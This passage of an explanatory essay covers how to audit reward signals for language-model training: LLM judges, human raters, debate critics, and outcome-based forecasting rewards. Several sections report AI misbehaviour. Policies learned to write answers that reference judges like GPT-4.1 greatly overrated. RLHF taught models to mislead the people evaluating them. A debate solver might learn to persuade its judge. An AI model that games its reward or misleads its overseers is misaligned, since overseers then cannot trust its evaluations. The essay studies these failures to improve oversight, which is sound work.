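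One objection is that a judge able to solve the problems is in effect writing an answer key, and oversight is hardest when no available judge can do that. Zhou's programming experiment supports this objection. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, a judge picked the one it rated best, and Zhou measured the gap between the judge's approval of the chosen programs and their results on unit tests. Answering first cut the gap from 38 points to 23 for an eight-billion-parameter judge, but widened it from 59 points to 64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can match exactly, which excludes essays and most advice.

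### Training that won over the reference judge

A policy can learn to fool a reference judge even when that judge is kept out of training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference. It scored answers to general prompts from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on those scores. Some judges gave only a score, while others reasoned first, having learned to imitate the reference's reasoning. After this training, the gap between the two kinds in how closely they agreed with the reference was much smaller than before.

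Each judge then supplied the reward for training small policies, and the reference graded those policies on 1,000 new prompts. With the score-only judges, the training reward kept rising while the reference's scores fell, as in earlier studies of overoptimization. With the reasoning judges, the reference's scores rose to a high level too. A developer who plotted both scores would have concluded that training had worked.

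But reading the outputs showed that the policies had learned to write answers that the reference greatly overrated, even though its instructions already included a rule against answers designed to win high scores. GPT-4.1 also overrated them. As the judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, it rated the creative writing of one eight-billion-parameter Llama policy above that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. That put the policy above much stronger models, including o4-mini.

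Liu and colleagues found that reasoning judges needed access to the reference's reasoning to produce policies that the reference rated highly. Imitating that reasoning may have taught the judges the reference's blind spots as well as its standards. The lack of any reference reasoning to imitate may also explain why Raychev and colleagues got higher ratings with judges that answered without reasoning. Since the reference supplied the final ratings in both studies, neither establishes which kind of judge trains a better writer.

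Gupta and Joshi list protecting the reference from this kind of exploitation as an open problem. A partial precaution is to choose a reference whose verdicts and reasoning the training judge has never learned from. That wouldn't have been enough here, because GPT-4.1 had no part in training the judges and was still fooled.

### People checking mostly correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback taught models to mislead the people evaluating them. Even when training hasn't made wrong answers more persuasive, people accept many of them, especially when they know the model is usually right.

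*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of this. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They first guessed, then questioned a GPT-3.5 model and answered again. The model had been right on three of each person's four questions when asked directly. The conversations raised accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but participants would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's original answer.

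Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did noticeably better on the questions the model had got wrong, but this comparison was exploratory.

The second study gave people more time and better sources. 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. They saw GPT-4's answers, which were again right 75% of the time, and half the freelancers also received research suggestions from GPT-4. Those with suggestions scored 73%, and those without scored 74%. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

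These models are old, and a stronger one might give better research suggestions but also make mistakes that are harder to find. The safer lesson for an audit is that raters who see the model's answer and know its reputation may add less independent evidence than their hours of work suggest.

### Testing raters where experts know the answer

Recchia and colleagues could measure these errors because specialists had checked the answers. Before relying on non-expert raters, an auditor can measure their errors in the same way, by having them grade outputs on questions that experts have settled. Researchers call this sandwiching because the model's ability falls between the raters' and the experts'.

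As with checkers, the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers are more informative than overall accuracy. Suppose 75% of the model's answers are right. A rater who accepts 85% of right answers and 59% of wrong ones is 74% accurate, slightly less than one who accepts everything. But this rater has a J of 0.26, and so gives training some useful information. Raters' verdicts may therefore still be useful even if their average accuracy is close to that of accepting every answer.

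The main objection is that success on settled questions may not extend to questions that no expert can answer. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both people and models alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were right less often. This suggests that people did well by answering when they already knew the answer and deferring to the model otherwise, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more. Some participants in the newer study caught errors because the model contradicted itself, but this won't help when a model is consistently wrong.

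Recchia and colleagues propose testing whether a method keeps working as questions get harder and models more capable. Consistent results across several levels of difficulty would be better evidence than a single test, but applying them to questions beyond the experts' ability would still be an extrapolation.

### Adding a critic

Debate gives a weak judge reasons to reject an answer as well as reasons to accept it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate improves reward labels. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle (finding the rule behind a set of grids) and argued for it. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons. A weaker model read the exchange and judged the solution right or wrong. In the comparison condition, the judge read only the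 solver's side.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, judged by GPT-OSS-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

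Chance could explain the last two results. In the three pairings that benefited, the critic cut the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and left its false-negative rate about the same. This pattern is useful for a reward because false positives train a policy to repeat bad behavior.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Neither condition held in the two pairings that showed no benefit. Among the correct verdicts reviewed, GPT-OSS-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing, so a single critique gets most of the benefit with much less compute.

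Five pairings are too few to establish this rule, especially since the three that benefited also involved the most capable models. More seriously, nobody trained a policy on these labels, and a solver rewarded for winning debates might learn to persuade the judge, as Zhou's policy did. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions before relying on debate. Testing them requires problems with known answers, and a test before training can't show whether the conditions will still hold afterwards.

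### Combining human and AI verdicts

People and models make partly different mistakes, so together they could form a better reference than either alone. In Shi and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items, and at least one of Sonnet and a committee of three people was right on 78.0%. To reach 78.0%, an auditor would have to know whose verdict to use on each item.

Shi and colleagues tried to predict this from the confidence of the people and the models. They tested 260 configurations, varying the dataset, the confidence measure, its calibration, and the pairing of people with models. Even when they picked the best rule for each configuration after seeing the test results, the combined verdicts averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. Confidence was too weak a guide, since Sonnet's stated confidence had an area under the ROC curve of 0.73 for predicting whether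 its own answer was right, and agreement within the human committee had only 0.64.

Having people and AI work on an item together is not an easy alternative, since raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions corrected fewer of its errors. When Gemini split tasks into smaller questions and suggested answers, the committees' overall accuracy rose by two points, but their accuracy on items that Gemini alone got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Giving raters evidence without the model's verdict may help. Shi and colleagues cite *Human-AI Complementarity* (2026), in which people given search results and evidence this way relied on AI more appropriately.

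An auditor can also send disagreements between people and AI to an expert, as with disagreements between a reward and its reference. Sonnet was right and the committee wrong on 15.5% of items, and the reverse held for 12.7%, so experts would have to review at least 28.2% of items. If the experts were always right, accuracy would be at least 78.0%, and only a random check of the items where Sonnet and the committee agreed would find the remaining errors.

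### Waiting for the outcome

Later events can settle some claims. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about politics, business and other news, showing it only articles published before a cutoff date. Gemini 2.5 Flash used later articles to determine what had happened and never saw the forecasts. For a forecast probability $p$, the reward was

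$$r = y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The highest average reward comes from stating the true probability. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.7 earns −0.61 on average and an overconfident 0.9 earns −0.76.

On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training lowered the model's Brier score (the average squared error of its forecasts) by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179, and halved its calibration error. The untrained model was a weak baseline, barely better than forecasting 50% every time, which would score 0.25. But the trained model also beat the much larger Qwen3-235B, which scored 0.211. All the researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, the company behind the platform that generated the data, so an independent replication would be useful.

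The great advantage of this reference is that persuasive writing can't change whether an event happened. Gemini may have recorded some outcomes wrongly, but the policy couldn't influence those mistakes. The usual objection to using outcomes is that they take too long to arrive. Turtel and colleagues avoid the delay by training on past events and hiding later news. But their questions took only days or weeks to resolve, and recent models' training data will already include the outcomes of many older events.

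Outcomes are a poorer reference for advice. If a company follows a model's plan and succeeds, nobody sees what would have happened under another plan, and luck may have mattered more than the plan's quality. Outcomes also don't show whether a good forecast came from sound reasoning.

### What an audit may claim

Anyone can confirm the factors of a large number with one multiplication, even if finding them took years, but judging whether a research plan will work may be as hard as writing a good one. Whether checking is easier also depends on the checker. In all five of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the strong model was more accurate at judging solutions than at solving the problems. However, a judge that accepted every solution would be as accurate as the solver, so a model that passes this test does better than accepting everything but may still miss most errors.

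| What can check the output | Example | What an audit may claim |
|---|---|---|
| A program that persuasion can't affect | A formal proof, or a calculation with a known answer | Error rates under the stated criterion, at any stage of training |
| A judge that can solve the problem independently | School mathematics with a capable judge | A false-positive rate no higher than the judge's own error rate on those problems |
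| Experts with enough time, or later events | A legal question, or a forecast | Error rates on the kinds of question sampled |
| No reliable check | A long-term research plan | Agreement with a named reference on a named set of outputs |

The limit in the second row applies to the problems the policy gets wrong, which are probably harder than average. If a judge solves 93% of all problems but only 70% of the ones the policy gets wrong, it could accept up to 30% of the policy's wrong answers, so the auditor should measure the judge's accuracy on those problems.

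A reliable check can be valuable even if it takes too many resources to apply everywhere. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which correct labels for 20% of the training problems prevented collapse under majority-vote rewards, provided the researchers targeted the problems instead of choosing them at random. In another, training with a Lean proof check on the majority answer gave an average score of 35.40, close to the 35.56 from training on true answers.

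An auditor might find that a reward for research plans agrees with three experts on 90% of the starting policy's outputs. The auditor can report that figure, along with the experts' instructions and how long they spent on each plan, but can't conclude that 90% of the rewards are right, because the experts and the reward may both overrate plans that merely sound convincing. The figure also doesn't apply to the trained policy, whose plans the experts haven't read.
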